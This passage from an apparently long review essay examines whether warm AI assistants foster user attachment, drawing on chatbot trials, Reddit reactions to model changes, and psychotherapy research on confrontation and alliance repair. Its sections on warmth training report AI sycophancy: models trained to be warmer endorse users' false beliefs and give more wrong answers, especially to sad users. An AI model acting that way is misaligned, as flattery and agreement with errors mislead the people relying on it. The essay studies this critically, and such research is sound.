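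Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer assistants. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Even people using the cold assistants became sadder about stopping.

Participants felt less understood each week, by 1.7 points, and the decline was faster with warmer assistants. Surprisingly, the same feeling rose in the three-week trial of sycophantic and neutral assistants. Differences in measurement may explain this, since Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the assistant, whereas the other team asked after every conversation. Participants in the British trial also talked to their assistant more often and may have noticed more of its repetitions. They still grew sadder about losing the assistant as they felt less understood by it.

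### Saying goodbye

People can report sadness in a questionnaire without feeling very much, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would give up a little of their own time to say goodbye to the assistant. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay.

About 44 percent chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6 points, against 35.9 among those who left without doing so, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm assistants but also fairly common with the coldest, so the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant. The researchers suspect that some people were curious about how such a formal machine would respond. If so, the response disappointed some of them, since almost 16 percent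 of those who said goodbye to the coldest assistant felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent with the other assistants.

People say "please" and "thank you" even to machines they have no feelings for, so some of the goodbyes may have been politeness. To estimate how many, the team ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single session with an assistant. Of these people, 28 percent said goodbye, and the assistant's warmth did not affect that rate. Politeness or curiosity could therefore explain much of the goodbye rate in the main trial, but probably not the whole 44 percent. The team did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

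The second trial also suggests that warmth takes time to have an effect. After a month of daily use, people with warm assistants rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future than people with cold ones did. Among people who had only a single session, there was no such difference a month later, so an experiment with one short conversation could easily miss the effect.

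### Wanting more and liking less

Wanting and liking usually go together, but in addictions a person may want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by estimating how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the assistant, and wanting by separation distress. In 23.4 percent of participants, liking fell while wanting rose.

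This pattern was roughly 5 percentage points more common among people who had a warm assistant than among those who had a cold one. The effect is small, but it could involve a lot of people if it holds for products with hundreds of millions of users.

These results do not show that almost a quarter of the participants were becoming dependent. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly. Sadness about an ending is also a loose measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. Separation distress jumped in the final week, so the end of the study itself pushed people into this group. This end-of-study effect applied to warm and cold assistants alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

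People felt a little better right after talking to a warm assistant, but that advantage faded over the month. By the end, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to cold assistants.

### The warm assistants also agreed more

Kirk and colleagues designed the vector to change warmth, but found that it also changed sycophancy, though most of the model's abilities were stable. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5. The trials stayed between −1 and 1, where the gap would be narrower, but participants with warm assistants very probably still received more agreement. Some of the extra 6 points of separation distress may therefore come from agreement.

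Agreement alone is unlikely to explain the differences in attachment. Sycophancy kept rising as warmth increased, whereas attachment peaked at moderate warmth and then fell. If attachment depended only on agreement, people should have been most attached to the warmest assistant. But agreement may still have strengthened attachment while some other feature of the warmest assistant, such as its claims to have had human experiences, put people off.

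In the policy debates, the researchers told the assistant to argue for a proposal whatever the participant thought of it, so participants who opposed the proposal were talking to an assistant instructed to disagree with them. Yet separation distress was only 1.9 points lower among people who debated policy than among people who discussed their emotional lives, and the difference was not significant. Debating policy with an assistant for a month evidently didn't stop people from being sad when it ended. Many of them may have agreed with the proposals, though, and disagreement about a policy such as rail fares hurts less than disagreement about one's family. It would be more informative to test whether, among participants who opposed the proposals, warm assistants caused more separation distress than cold ones.

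### Friendliness and agreement varied separately

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to separate the two traits. They had 224 Americans chat with GPT-4o about self-driving cars for about six minutes. The assistant either took the participant's side once it knew their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. One of the four combinations was a friendly assistant that didn't adopt the participant's view.

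Agreement and friendliness had different effects. Assistants that took the participant's side caused less irritation and resistance than those that gave both sides (an average of 2.09 against 2.75). Complimentary assistants gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale). People who felt more of this contact also trusted the assistant more, particularly on a scale of emotional trust. That scale includes an item on whether the person would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the assistant, which is close to separation distress.

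The combination of the two traits also affected how authentic the assistant seemed, again on a seven-point scale.

| Manner | Takes the user's side | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A complimentary assistant seemed more authentic when it didn't adopt the user's opinion, while a neutral assistant seemed more authentic when it did. Sun and Wang think that praise and agreement together make people suspect a motive. If they are right, a warm assistant's friendliness would look more sincere if it sometimes challenged the user. An assistant could also win trust by agreeing in a dry, professional tone, which users may find harder to recognise as flattery.

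The evidence for this is thin. The overall pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors suggest that neither row's difference is clearly larger than chance could produce. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary assistants 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The two traits were not fully separate either. The instructions for the complimentary assistant suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", so even the version that gave both sides might begin by agreeing. Sun and Wang's "friendly" assistant therefore offered warmth, praise and some validation together. Six minutes is also too short for attachment to develop, so their results are about trust.

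### Why training for warmth brings agreement with it

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, also found that both traits changed together when they used a more common method than the steering vector. They took replies from real conversations between people and chatbots, had a model rewrite them to be warmer while keeping the content, and trained five language models on the results. They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

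The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. A warm model was therefore more likely to endorse the user's mistake, but only about 4 of the 11 points are specific to agreeing, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap was 11.9 points even if they had not stated a false belief.

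Training of any kind can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold-trained models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that warmth caused the increase in errors. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), found that asking for warmth in a prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

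Their explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which warmth and accommodation tend to occur together. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant, so a model that learns to sound like a close friend may also learn a friend's reluctance to contradict. However, the training itself created part of the link, because the researchers counted validating language as a mark of warmth and trained the models to produce it. The questions also had factual answers, and a model that agrees with a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, might still refuse to approve of bad behavior, such as shouting at a birthday dinner.

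This makes it hard to tell from commercial assistants whether people become attached to warmth or to agreement. If a company makes its model friendlier, the model will probably also agree more, and users who grow fonder of it could be responding to either change. Comparing two companies' products has the same problem. Making a model colder doesn't reliably remove sycophancy either, since some of the cold models made no fewer errors than the originals.

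Developers can still separate warmth from agreement if they aim to. The challenging bot in the study by Rehani and colleagues agreed far less than the flattering one but seemed almost as excited to talk. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of training for warmth alone. They did not try training a model both to be warm and to contradict people, as a developer who wanted a warmly challenging assistant would.

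### An engaging voice

Using a warmer assistant for a month doesn't always increase attachment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran the 28-day study with OpenAI in which some people's preference for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type to GPT-4o, speak to a version with a neutral and professional voice, or speak to one with an engaging voice that was more expressive in intonation and wording. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the end, they measured emotional dependence, including distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it.

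The study's first version, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended up less dependent than people who typed. The final version, from October 2025, replaces that finding and reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on dependence, loneliness, time with other people or problematic use.

A weakness in the March analysis may explain the change. It compared people who had spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, but the chatbot's style affected how long they spent. On average, people spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 typing. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was about average. Comparing the two would make typing look more likely to cause dependence, even if it had no such effect.

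Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Because usage time wasn't randomly assigned, we can't tell from this study whether long conversations made people lonelier and more dependent or whether lonely people talked for longer.

The absence of an effect is hard to reconcile with the British trial. Sample size is probably not the reason, since each version of the chatbot had more than 300 users. A more likely explanation is the contrast between the styles. Kirk and colleagues compared warm assistants with deliberately cold ones, whereas Fang and colleagues' baseline was ordinary GPT-4o, which is already fairly warm. The questions also differed. Fang and colleagues used a measure of dependence that extends to severe, addiction-like bonds, and after the first week their participants averaged only 1.45 on its five-point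 scale. A person could be somewhat sad that a month of conversations was over and still score near the bottom. Warmth may well increase mild attachment without much affecting dependence, at least within four weeks.

### When an assistant's personality changes

Trials last a few weeks, but some people have used the same assistant for years. Their reactions when a company changes the assistant's personality show how attached they had become. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues used 54,861 Reddit posts to study two such changes, OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to the companion app Replika. Boles reports that Replika's owner abruptly removed the bots' ability to take part in erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The share of negative posts then rose from 13 to 38 percent, a bigger jump than after GPT-5's release, and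 some adult users took the change as a romantic rejection.

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common after both updates. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent of those on Replika and 15 percent of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". These are counts of words in posts, so they can't establish that anyone was clinically depressed. The stronger reaction among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but OpenAI had also announced its update in advance, so some ChatGPT users may have been better prepared.

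Grief of this kind is good evidence that people were already attached to the model, but poor evidence of why. Three people who wrote to GPT-4o every evening could have become attached for different reasons. One might have loved it because it always took her side against her boss, another because it was funny and asked after his dog, and the third because she had told it about her day for so long that the habit had become part of her life. The new model agreed less, sounded cooler and was unfamiliar, so each would have lost what they valued, and all three might post that their friend was gone.

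The Replika update made a more specific change by removing erotic roleplay, and it shows that people can grieve even when their companion hasn't become less agreeable in general. But the removed feature may not be what created the bond. Users who mourned its loss may have become attached through months of ordinary conversation, then taken the sudden refusal as a sign that the companion no longer loved them.

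OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o is even less informative about causes because it took away the model's agreement, warmth and familiar phrasing all at once, leaving users nothing to compare.

Familiarity deserves more attention in this debate. In the British trial, separation distress rose over the month even among people with cold assistants, which offered less warmth and probably less agreement than ordinary chatbots. The approaching end of the study explains some of the increase, but people also found the cold assistants more engaging as the weeks went by. Someone who started with GPT-5 and talked to it every evening for a year might grieve in much the same way when OpenAI replaced it.

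## Confrontation in psychotherapy

People can only grow attached to a less agreeable assistant through familiarity if they keep using it long enough. Psychotherapists have argued for decades about whether clients stay with a therapist who confronts them, and researchers have run many trials on the question, mostly with people who drink too much.

As White and Miller recount in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007), many American addiction counsellors from the late 1950s onwards confronted their clients with shouting, ridicule and deliberate humiliation. Harry Tiebout, a doctor whose writings influenced alcoholism treatment, believed that alcoholics had inflated egos and used denial to avoid reality. Counsellors concluded that ordinary sympathy would never work, so they had to break the client down before building him up again. But researchers never found a personality typical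 of addicts, and in one study the patients who showed more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better. White and Miller suspect that counsellors caused much of the denial they saw. People defend themselves when accused, and the counsellor then takes the defence as proof that he needs to push harder.

### Four decades of trials

White and Miller found no clinical trial showing that confrontational counselling worked. In many trials it made no difference, and in several it did harm. The table gives four of the worst results.

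| Confrontational treatment | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching videotapes of oneself drunk | A control group | 56 percent dropped out, against 10 percent |
| Group therapy meant to trigger insight | Behavioural group therapy | Four times the drop-out rate |
| A veterans' programme that stressed past failures | A programme with empathic staff who built up self-esteem | Less than half the abstinence rate after a year |
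| Eight weeks of group therapy for offenders | Routine institutional treatment | No better overall, and more reoffending among those with low self-esteem |

The two drop-out results are the most relevant to attachment, because a client who is fond of a therapist has a reason to keep coming. However, the treatments differed in more than the amount of confrontation. Behavioural therapy may have kept clients by giving them something useful to do, and others may have dropped out because watching themselves drunk was unpleasant, regardless of how the therapist treated them.

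Miller also had a stake in the conclusion because he developed motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing and answers objections with empathy. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes the method as a clear contrast to the confrontational style of the time.

Whether confrontation appears to work also depends on what counts as confrontation. In a Romanian trial, researchers showed patients videotapes of themselves in delirium tremens, a dangerous state of confusion that can follow alcohol withdrawal, and explained the symptoms. These patients relapsed less than the comparison group. Two commentators called the treatment confrontational, but White and Miller suggest that gentle explanation may work quite differently from an attack. They also note that the researcher who gave the treatment collected all the follow-up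 data and knew which patients had received it.

### Synanon

The history of Synanon seems to contradict the trials. In January 1958, Charles Dederich, who had been sober for less than a year, began holding loud discussion meetings for alcoholics in California. That September, after a conflict with local Alcoholics Anonymous groups, he and his followers left the organisation and formed Synanon, a community of recovering addicts run by its members. Its central ritual was the Game, a group session in which members attacked and ridiculed one another and nothing they revealed was confidential.

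Yet Synanon attracted people and kept many of them. Some addicts got clean there for the first time in years. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American treatment programmes had modelled themselves on it, and over 2,000 people who weren't addicts were paying to join its groups.

This loyalty may have come from other things Synanon gave its members rather than from the harsh confrontation. White and Miller describe mutual support as intense as the attacks. Everyone who gave abuse in the Game also took it, and members who behaved well earned responsibility and status. Someone could love Synanon for the friends, the job and the sobriety, and put up with the Game to keep them.

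Leaving was also risky. Members lived with the people who confronted them, and there were few other treatments for addiction, so anyone who walked out could lose their home, their friends and their best chance of staying clean. When one newcomer objected to taking orders, Dederich told him to obey or get off the property, and suggested that he might be back after a prison term or an overdose. Fear of these losses can keep people in a place they don't like. We also can't judge the Game's effect from those who stayed, since the members who hated it most had probably left.

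The paying outsiders are harder to explain, since they had homes to go to and could stop whenever they liked. Evidently, at least some people will seek out harsh treatment when they are with the right people. But we don't know how many of the outsiders came back after the first few sessions.

Many programmes took up Synanon's techniques without its community, and professional counsellors began to confront clients who could not confront them in return. David Deitch, a leader in the movement, complained that the Game had become little more than a "verbal fistfight" once it lost the affection that had surrounded it. Trials of confrontational therapy groups found either no benefit or more people leaving, which suggests that attack alone does not make people loyal. The comparison is imperfect because the programmes also treated different people, some of them under court order. It also doesn't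 rule out that alternating cruelty and kindness, a form of intermittent validation, bound members to Synanon. But a chatbot that insults its users offers them no housemates, no promotion and no refuge from prison, so Synanon gives little reason to expect that they would grow attached to it.

### Forty-two problem drinkers

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) compared confrontation with a gentler counselling style while keeping most other things the same. The researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up on their drinking and randomly assigned them to confrontational counselling, client-centred counselling or a waiting list. In client-centred counselling, the counsellor mostly listens and reflects back what the client means. The same counsellors delivered both styles, and the researchers coded audiotapes of the sessions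 to confirm that the styles differed.

Clients resisted significantly more when counsellors confronted them. Because the researchers assigned the styles at random, we can be fairly confident that confrontation caused the extra resistance. An earlier study from 1985, cited by White and Miller, supports this. Therapists in that study raised and lowered the same client's resistance within one session by switching between confronting and listening.

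The effect on drinking is much less certain. People who had the check-up cut their drinking by 57 percent within six weeks, and they were still drinking less a year later. White and Miller report reductions of 69 percent after client-centred counselling and 41 percent after confrontation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With roughly 14 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that the two styles work equally well.

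Miller, Benefield and Tonigan also found that the more a counsellor confronted a client during the sessions, the more that client was drinking a year later. The correlation was 0.65, so the amount of confrontation could statistically account for 42 percent (0.65 squared) of the variation in later drinking. But clients were randomly assigned only to a counselling style, not to a particular amount of confrontation. A man who insists that a bottle of whisky a day is normal will provoke more confrontation than a man who has already decided to cut down, and he will probably be drinking more a year later whatever the counsellor does.

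The trial provides good evidence that confrontation makes people resist, but weak evidence that it keeps them drinking. It provides almost no evidence about attachment, because two sessions leave little time for a bond to form. Resistance also doesn't imply disengagement, since a user can enjoy arguing with an assistant for forty minutes.

### Feeling recognised and feeling controlled

A client might dislike a challenge because the therapist doesn't seem to see or respect her, or because he seems to be telling her how to live. Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026), in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, measured these two reactions separately. They asked 972 Hebrew-speaking adults in Israel to imagine telling a psychologist, early in treatment, that other people never truly see or appreciate them and that they respond with anger, withdrawal or defensiveness. Each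 participant then read one of two replies, chosen at random.

In the validating reply, the psychologist acknowledges the client's pain, calls her reactions understandable and suggests exploring them together at a pace that feels safe. In the challenging reply, he tells her that she reacts with "excessive intensity", that other people are only part of the problem, and that she must stop justifying the pattern and take responsibility for it.

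The effect sizes below follow from the published test statistics.

| Reader's reaction | Effect of the validating reply (d) |
|---|---|
| Feeling recognised | 0.42 higher |
| Feeling controlled and resisting it | 0.67 lower |
| Willingness to continue with the therapist | 0.21 higher |
| Expected alliance with the therapist | 0.12 higher (not significant) |
| Therapist's credibility | 0.02 higher (not significant) |
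| Expected benefit of treatment | 0.02 higher (not significant) |

The challenging reply clearly made people feel less recognised and more controlled, yet it hardly affected how good they thought the therapist was. On a five-point scale of alliance, feeling more recognised accounts for an advantage of about 0.14 points for the validating reply, and feeling less controlled for another 0.12. Together these predict an advantage of 0.26 points, but the actual advantage was only 0.08, so something else about the challenging reply seems to have offset most of the two effects. Besser and Zeigler-Hill suggest that the therapist may have come across as more serious, direct or authoritative, though they didn't measure any of this.

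If they're right, a therapist who challenged clients while making them feel recognised and free to disagree might do better than either therapist in the experiment, which didn't test that combination. The challenging psychologist never acknowledges the client's hurt, and the validating one also partly agrees with her by saying that her reactions aren't exaggerated. The experiment therefore resembles a comparison of the affirming assistant with the coldly challenging one, without the warm challenge that developers would presumably prefer.

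Participants also found the challenging reply less harsh than experts did. Eight expert judges rated it 1.75 out of 5 for being validating and respectful, compared with 4.50 for the other reply. Participants rated the two replies 3.59 and 3.96. Perhaps people expect some plain speaking from a psychologist and take it as respect, but they may not respond the same way to a chatbot.

More importantly, these people only imagined being this psychologist's clients. About 12 percent were in therapy at the time, but none had confided in him or had an appointment with him to skip. Someone who approves of a blunt therapist on paper might feel quite differently just after telling him about her loneliness for the first time. In real therapy, the small effect on willingness to continue could be much larger, or it could fade as the client got to know him.

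### People who resist control

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that feeling controlled provokes people because it threatens a freedom they believe is rightfully theirs. They enter a state called reactance and try to win the freedom back, often by doing the opposite of what they were told. Some people are much more prone to reactance than others.

In *Resistance/Reactance Level*, Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011) combined 12 studies with 1,102 patients and found that reactant patients, meaning those who resist control, did better with less directive therapists, while other patients did better with more directive ones. More directive therapists do more to set the pace of therapy and tell the client what needs to change. The benefit of a good match was large (d = 0.82). An update by Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018), *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, covered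 13 controlled studies and found that highly reactant patients benefited nearly as much from less directive therapy (d = 0.79), while the others benefited from more directive therapy, but less strongly. In *Less directiveness by therapists improves drinking outcomes of reactant clients*, Karno and Longabaugh (2005) also found that reactant people in alcoholism treatment did better with less directive therapists.

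These effect sizes describe the match between patient and therapist, so they don't mean that gentle therapists do better on average. A more challenging assistant could likewise suit some users and put off others.

The measurements behind these numbers are fairly crude. As Beutler and colleagues acknowledge, few of the studies measured how directive each therapist was. Many inferred it from the type of therapy, and some inferred resistance from a patient's diagnosis. *Therapeutic reactance as a predictor of outcome* describes a counterexample, a trial with 347 chronically depressed patients in which the more reactant ones did better in a directive talking therapy on two of four scales. The researchers think reactant patients can benefit from directive therapy if the therapist responds flexibly when the relationship comes under strain.

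Directing someone also differs from disagreeing with them. An assistant that tells a user she was right about her sister and should cut her off tonight is agreeing with her while trying to direct her. If it instead says the evidence of her sister's contempt is weak and leaves the decision to her, it is disagreeing without directing. The research on reactance mainly gives reasons to avoid directing. A developer could probably avoid a good deal of reactance by having the assistant state its disagreement without telling the user what to do.

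Some people, however, engage more when provoked. Beutler and colleagues describe Ray, a 34-year-old cocaine user who was sent to therapy by his lawyer and spent two sessions in sullen silence. His therapist suggested that he wasn't yet strong enough to face parts of his relationships, and encouraged him to avoid talking about anything personal. Ray resented the suggestion that he was weak and gradually began to open up. A single case is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a person might keep returning to a critic to prove the critic wrong, without feeling understood.

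### Supportive disagreement

Douglas Polcin, an addiction researcher, thought that the reaction against confrontation had gone too far. In *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing* (2006), he argues that many counsellors had learned the listening half of motivational interviewing but neglected the half in which they steer the client towards change. He redefines confrontation as drawing attention to how a client's drug or alcohol use may harm them, and considers it an essential part of motivational interviewing.

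White and Miller take a similar view. They propose treating confrontation as a goal, in which the client comes face to face with their situation, and leaving open how the counsellor achieves it. Counsellors who watched demonstrations of motivational interviewing sometimes remarked that it was very confrontational. By this standard, an assistant that gently mentions the spoiled birthday confronts its user as much as one that sneers about it. The failed trials mostly tested harsh or authoritarian methods, so they are evidence against sneering but provide little evidence about gentler confrontation.

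*Describing therapeutic projects across sequences* (Weiste, 2015) analysed recordings of 70 therapy sessions for moments when therapists disagreed with clients' accounts of their own experience. In unsupportive disagreement, the therapist held to a different view, dismissed the client's claim as unrealistic and claimed to know the client's experience better than the client did. Clients became irritated and angry, and the conversation eventually turned to problems in the relationship between client and therapist. In supportive disagreement, the therapist looked for common ground, validated the client's emotion and treated the client as the authority on their own life. Clients then tended to confirm what they had said and elaborate on it.

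In the birthday example, it would be unsupportive for an assistant to tell the woman that she was only embarrassed, not really hurt, because that overrules her about her own feelings. A supportive reply would acknowledge that she knows her sister far better than an assistant could, and then ask whether the sister is late for everyone. This reply still casts doubt on her theory, but it also invites her to say more, which matters for attachment if disclosure helps bonds form.

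Weiste's recordings can't establish that the therapist's manner caused these reactions, because therapists may find it easier to disagree supportively with clients who are already inclined to listen. The same problem affects the studies that count therapists' statements. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) reviewed ten such studies, with 121 patients in total. Challenging and controlling statements tended to go with worse symptoms, and supportive and exploratory ones with better symptoms. In the largest study, however, some directive statements also went with improvement.

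Only three of the ten studies measured the alliance, and their results were inconclusive. In one of them, therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance was weak, probably because they noticed that things were going badly and tried to help, not because support damages the relationship. Similarly, some of the link between challenge and bad outcomes could arise because therapists challenge patients who aren't getting better.

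Therapists can also sustain a long disagreement without losing the client. Guxholli, Voutilainen and Peräkylä (2021), in *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance*, studied 18 sessions of psychoanalytic therapy with two patients in Albania. They identified 117 moments when a therapist collaborated with the patient, for example by finishing the patient's sentence or rephrasing his point. Of these, 32 came during a disagreement. They eased the strain for a while, and the therapist could then return to the disputed point without having conceded it. An assistant could do the same when a user pushes back, without giving in.

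One of these disagreements was about whether the patient, a man in his late twenties, should be in therapy at all. He had been coming for nearly two years, and his therapist had long questioned whether he needed to. He said it wasn't really necessary, but he liked it and wanted to continue. His wish to continue is closer to attachment than most of what the other researchers measured, which was drinking, symptoms, drop-out and expectations. Drop-out doesn't measure attachment directly, since a client can stay because a judge ordered it or leave a therapist he loves because he has recovered. Given the drop-out figures, a hostile assistant would probably lose users, especially as closing an app is much easier than walking out of a hospital. The recordings show that people can keep talking to someone who disagrees with them kindly. The Albanian patient evidently liked his therapist, but that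 may have been for her humour or her attention, and he may only have put up with the argument.

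## Alliance, repair after conflict, and dependence on a therapist

Many psychotherapists think that a disagreement can strengthen the bond between therapist and client if the two deal with the strain it causes. A client who merely puts up with the argument is no fonder of the therapist afterwards. If the same is true of AI assistants, users could become more attached to an assistant that challenges them than to one that never annoys them.

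The theory starts from what clients expect. A woman whose parents met every complaint with anger or silence will probably keep her complaints to herself as an adult. A therapist who always takes her side gives her no reason to complain, so she never finds out how he would react. When she eventually objects to something, and he stays interested in her without getting angry or giving way, she learns that this relationship can survive a disagreement. She may then trust him with things she used to hide.

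### How therapists repair a rupture

A rupture can be a strain in the bond or a disagreement about goals or tasks. Muran (2019) admits in *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* that the word is misleading, and many ruptures are far less dramatic than it suggests. In a confrontation rupture, the client usually does the confronting, by complaining or rejecting what the therapist proposes. In a withdrawal rupture, the client moves away by giving short answers, changing the subject or agreeing too readily.

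Withdrawal is easy to miss. In the studies Muran reviews, patients' ratings indicated a rupture in 25 to 68 percent of therapies, while trained observers found withdrawal in every session they coded. Iovoli, Baranowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, found withdrawal more often than confrontation in the first three sessions of 64 German patients. Withdrawal can also look like friendliness. Luo, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, analysed three films in which a patient called Gloria talks to three therapists. With Carl Rogers, whose method relied on support and empathy, she tended to be warmer when she was withdrawing. This is one patient in one session, but it suggests that a pleasant "you're probably right" can be a sign of withdrawal.

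Suppose the woman who shouted at her sister takes the quarrel to a therapist, who remarks that one late arrival doesn't prove much. "You're probably right," she says, and starts talking about work. "I think I lost you there," he says. "You were telling me how much that evening hurt, and I went straight to whether you'd read your sister correctly." She says it doesn't matter. He says it might, and asks what it was like to hear his remark about her sister. "Like being at home," she says. "Nobody asks why I'm angry. They just tell me to calm down." He apologizes for skipping that question too, and asks it now. She talks about it for ten minutes. Then he says, "I still doubt that being late means she has no respect for you. Can we come back to that?"

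The therapist recognised the withdrawal, acknowledged his part in it and explored what had happened from her side. In doing so he learned that she needed somebody to take her anger seriously. Muran and his colleague Jeremy Safran proposed roughly this sequence. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* also describes a more practical repair for ruptures that need less, in which the therapist explains the reason for a task, discusses alternatives and changes the task if necessary. The experts surveyed for *Clinical consensus strategies to repair ruptures in the therapeutic alliance* (2018) favoured validating the client and exploring the rupture while it was happening, and mostly advised leaving pressure to change for later sessions.

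In an example Muran bases on a real session, a young woman arrived excited about a singer who had made a rude gesture during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist hadn't heard about it, and she told him that he didn't care about the things that mattered to her. He tried to understand, but she cut him off. After an anxious silence he admitted, "I'm really hesitant to say anything right now." She then withdrew. When he noticed and asked what she was feeling, she said she was afraid he would reject her for having been so angry. She turned out to admire the singer's audacity, and she both wanted and feared to be like that herself. The therapist's remark about being hesitant was an example of metacommunication, or talking about the conversation while it is going on, and it also disclosed his own feelings.

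The evidence for these steps is limited. Muran and Safran tested their model on 16 sessions from eight cases, and Muran regrets that nobody has yet verified it on a large scale.

### Does repair strengthen the bond or only rescue it?

Therapy tends to go better when the alliance is good. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome of treatment, so the alliance statistically accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. A good alliance was also associated with a lower risk of dropping out, but more weakly (0.18). The correlation with outcome was almost identical in therapy by internet, email, video or telephone (0.275). People evidently don't have to meet a therapist in person to form a useful alliance, but this doesn't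 show whether they can form one with a program.

Patients who are already recovering may think more kindly of their therapist. Flückiger and colleagues checked this with 66 studies that had adjusted for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they improved early on. The correlation between alliance and recovery fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, so early recovery is unlikely to explain most of it. But researchers can't randomly assign patients a good or bad alliance, so an unmeasured factor, such as a talent for getting on with people, could still help patients both to like their therapist and to recover.

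In a 2018 meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,314 patients, Eubanks, Muran and Safran found a correlation of 0.29 between repairing ruptures in the alliance and a good outcome (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). The meta-analysis also appeared as a book chapter, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019). The chapter's abstract says that they compared patients whose therapists repaired ruptures with patients whose ruptures stayed unrepaired. However, *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a summary of the same research by Drug and Alcohol Findings, says the comparison group also included patients who had no ruptures.

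Even if patients do better after a repaired rupture than after an unrepaired one, this doesn't show that conflict strengthens a relationship. To show that, researchers would have to find that repaired ruptures lead to better results than having no rupture at all. Huggett, Gooding and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy and suicidal experiences*, cite one study with that result and suggest that clients may learn from the struggle. That study, by Stiles and colleagues, had 79 clients, and only about 17 of them showed the pattern of rupture and repair.

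Ruptures are associated with worse therapy outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026), the first meta-analysis of this question, found a correlation of −0.21. It included only four studies, with 301 clients, and couldn't separate repaired ruptures from unrepaired ones. In one of the four studies, of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, ruptures in the third session were associated with less improvement in social adjustment and ruptures in the fifteenth with more. But the later ruptures were also associated with less improvement in symptoms, so the study only partly supports the idea that conflict does more good once a relationship is established.

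Another problem is that many researchers count a repair whenever a client's after-session ratings of the alliance drop and then recover. Ratings that drop by chance tend to recover anyway, and a client who had a bad week at work may rate everything lower, including the therapist. The ratings would also recover if the therapist had just given in. Muran himself asks what these drops and recoveries show, and whether clients' ratings measure alliance or compliance, since he and his colleagues once found that friendly, submissive patients reported better alliances early in treatment.

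Experiments on training give better evidence about cause and effect. Eubanks, Muran and Safran found six studies that compared therapists trained to repair ruptures with other therapists. Patients of the trained therapists did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (r = 0.11, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.30). Even a clear benefit would have been a reason only to train therapists to repair ruptures, not to cause more of them.

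In one training trial, Muran and his colleagues first taught trainee therapists a standard 30-session cognitive-behavioural treatment, then added training in repair after session 8 for one group and after session 16 for the other. After the extra training, therapists criticised and controlled their patients less and affirmed them more. The patients spoke more openly, and their behaviour became less appeasing and less dependent. Good repair might therefore bring patients closer to their therapist while making them less submissive. But the therapists changed several things at once, and the researchers measured how patients behaved in sessions, which may not match how much they felt they needed the therapist between sessions.

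### Validation with pressure to change

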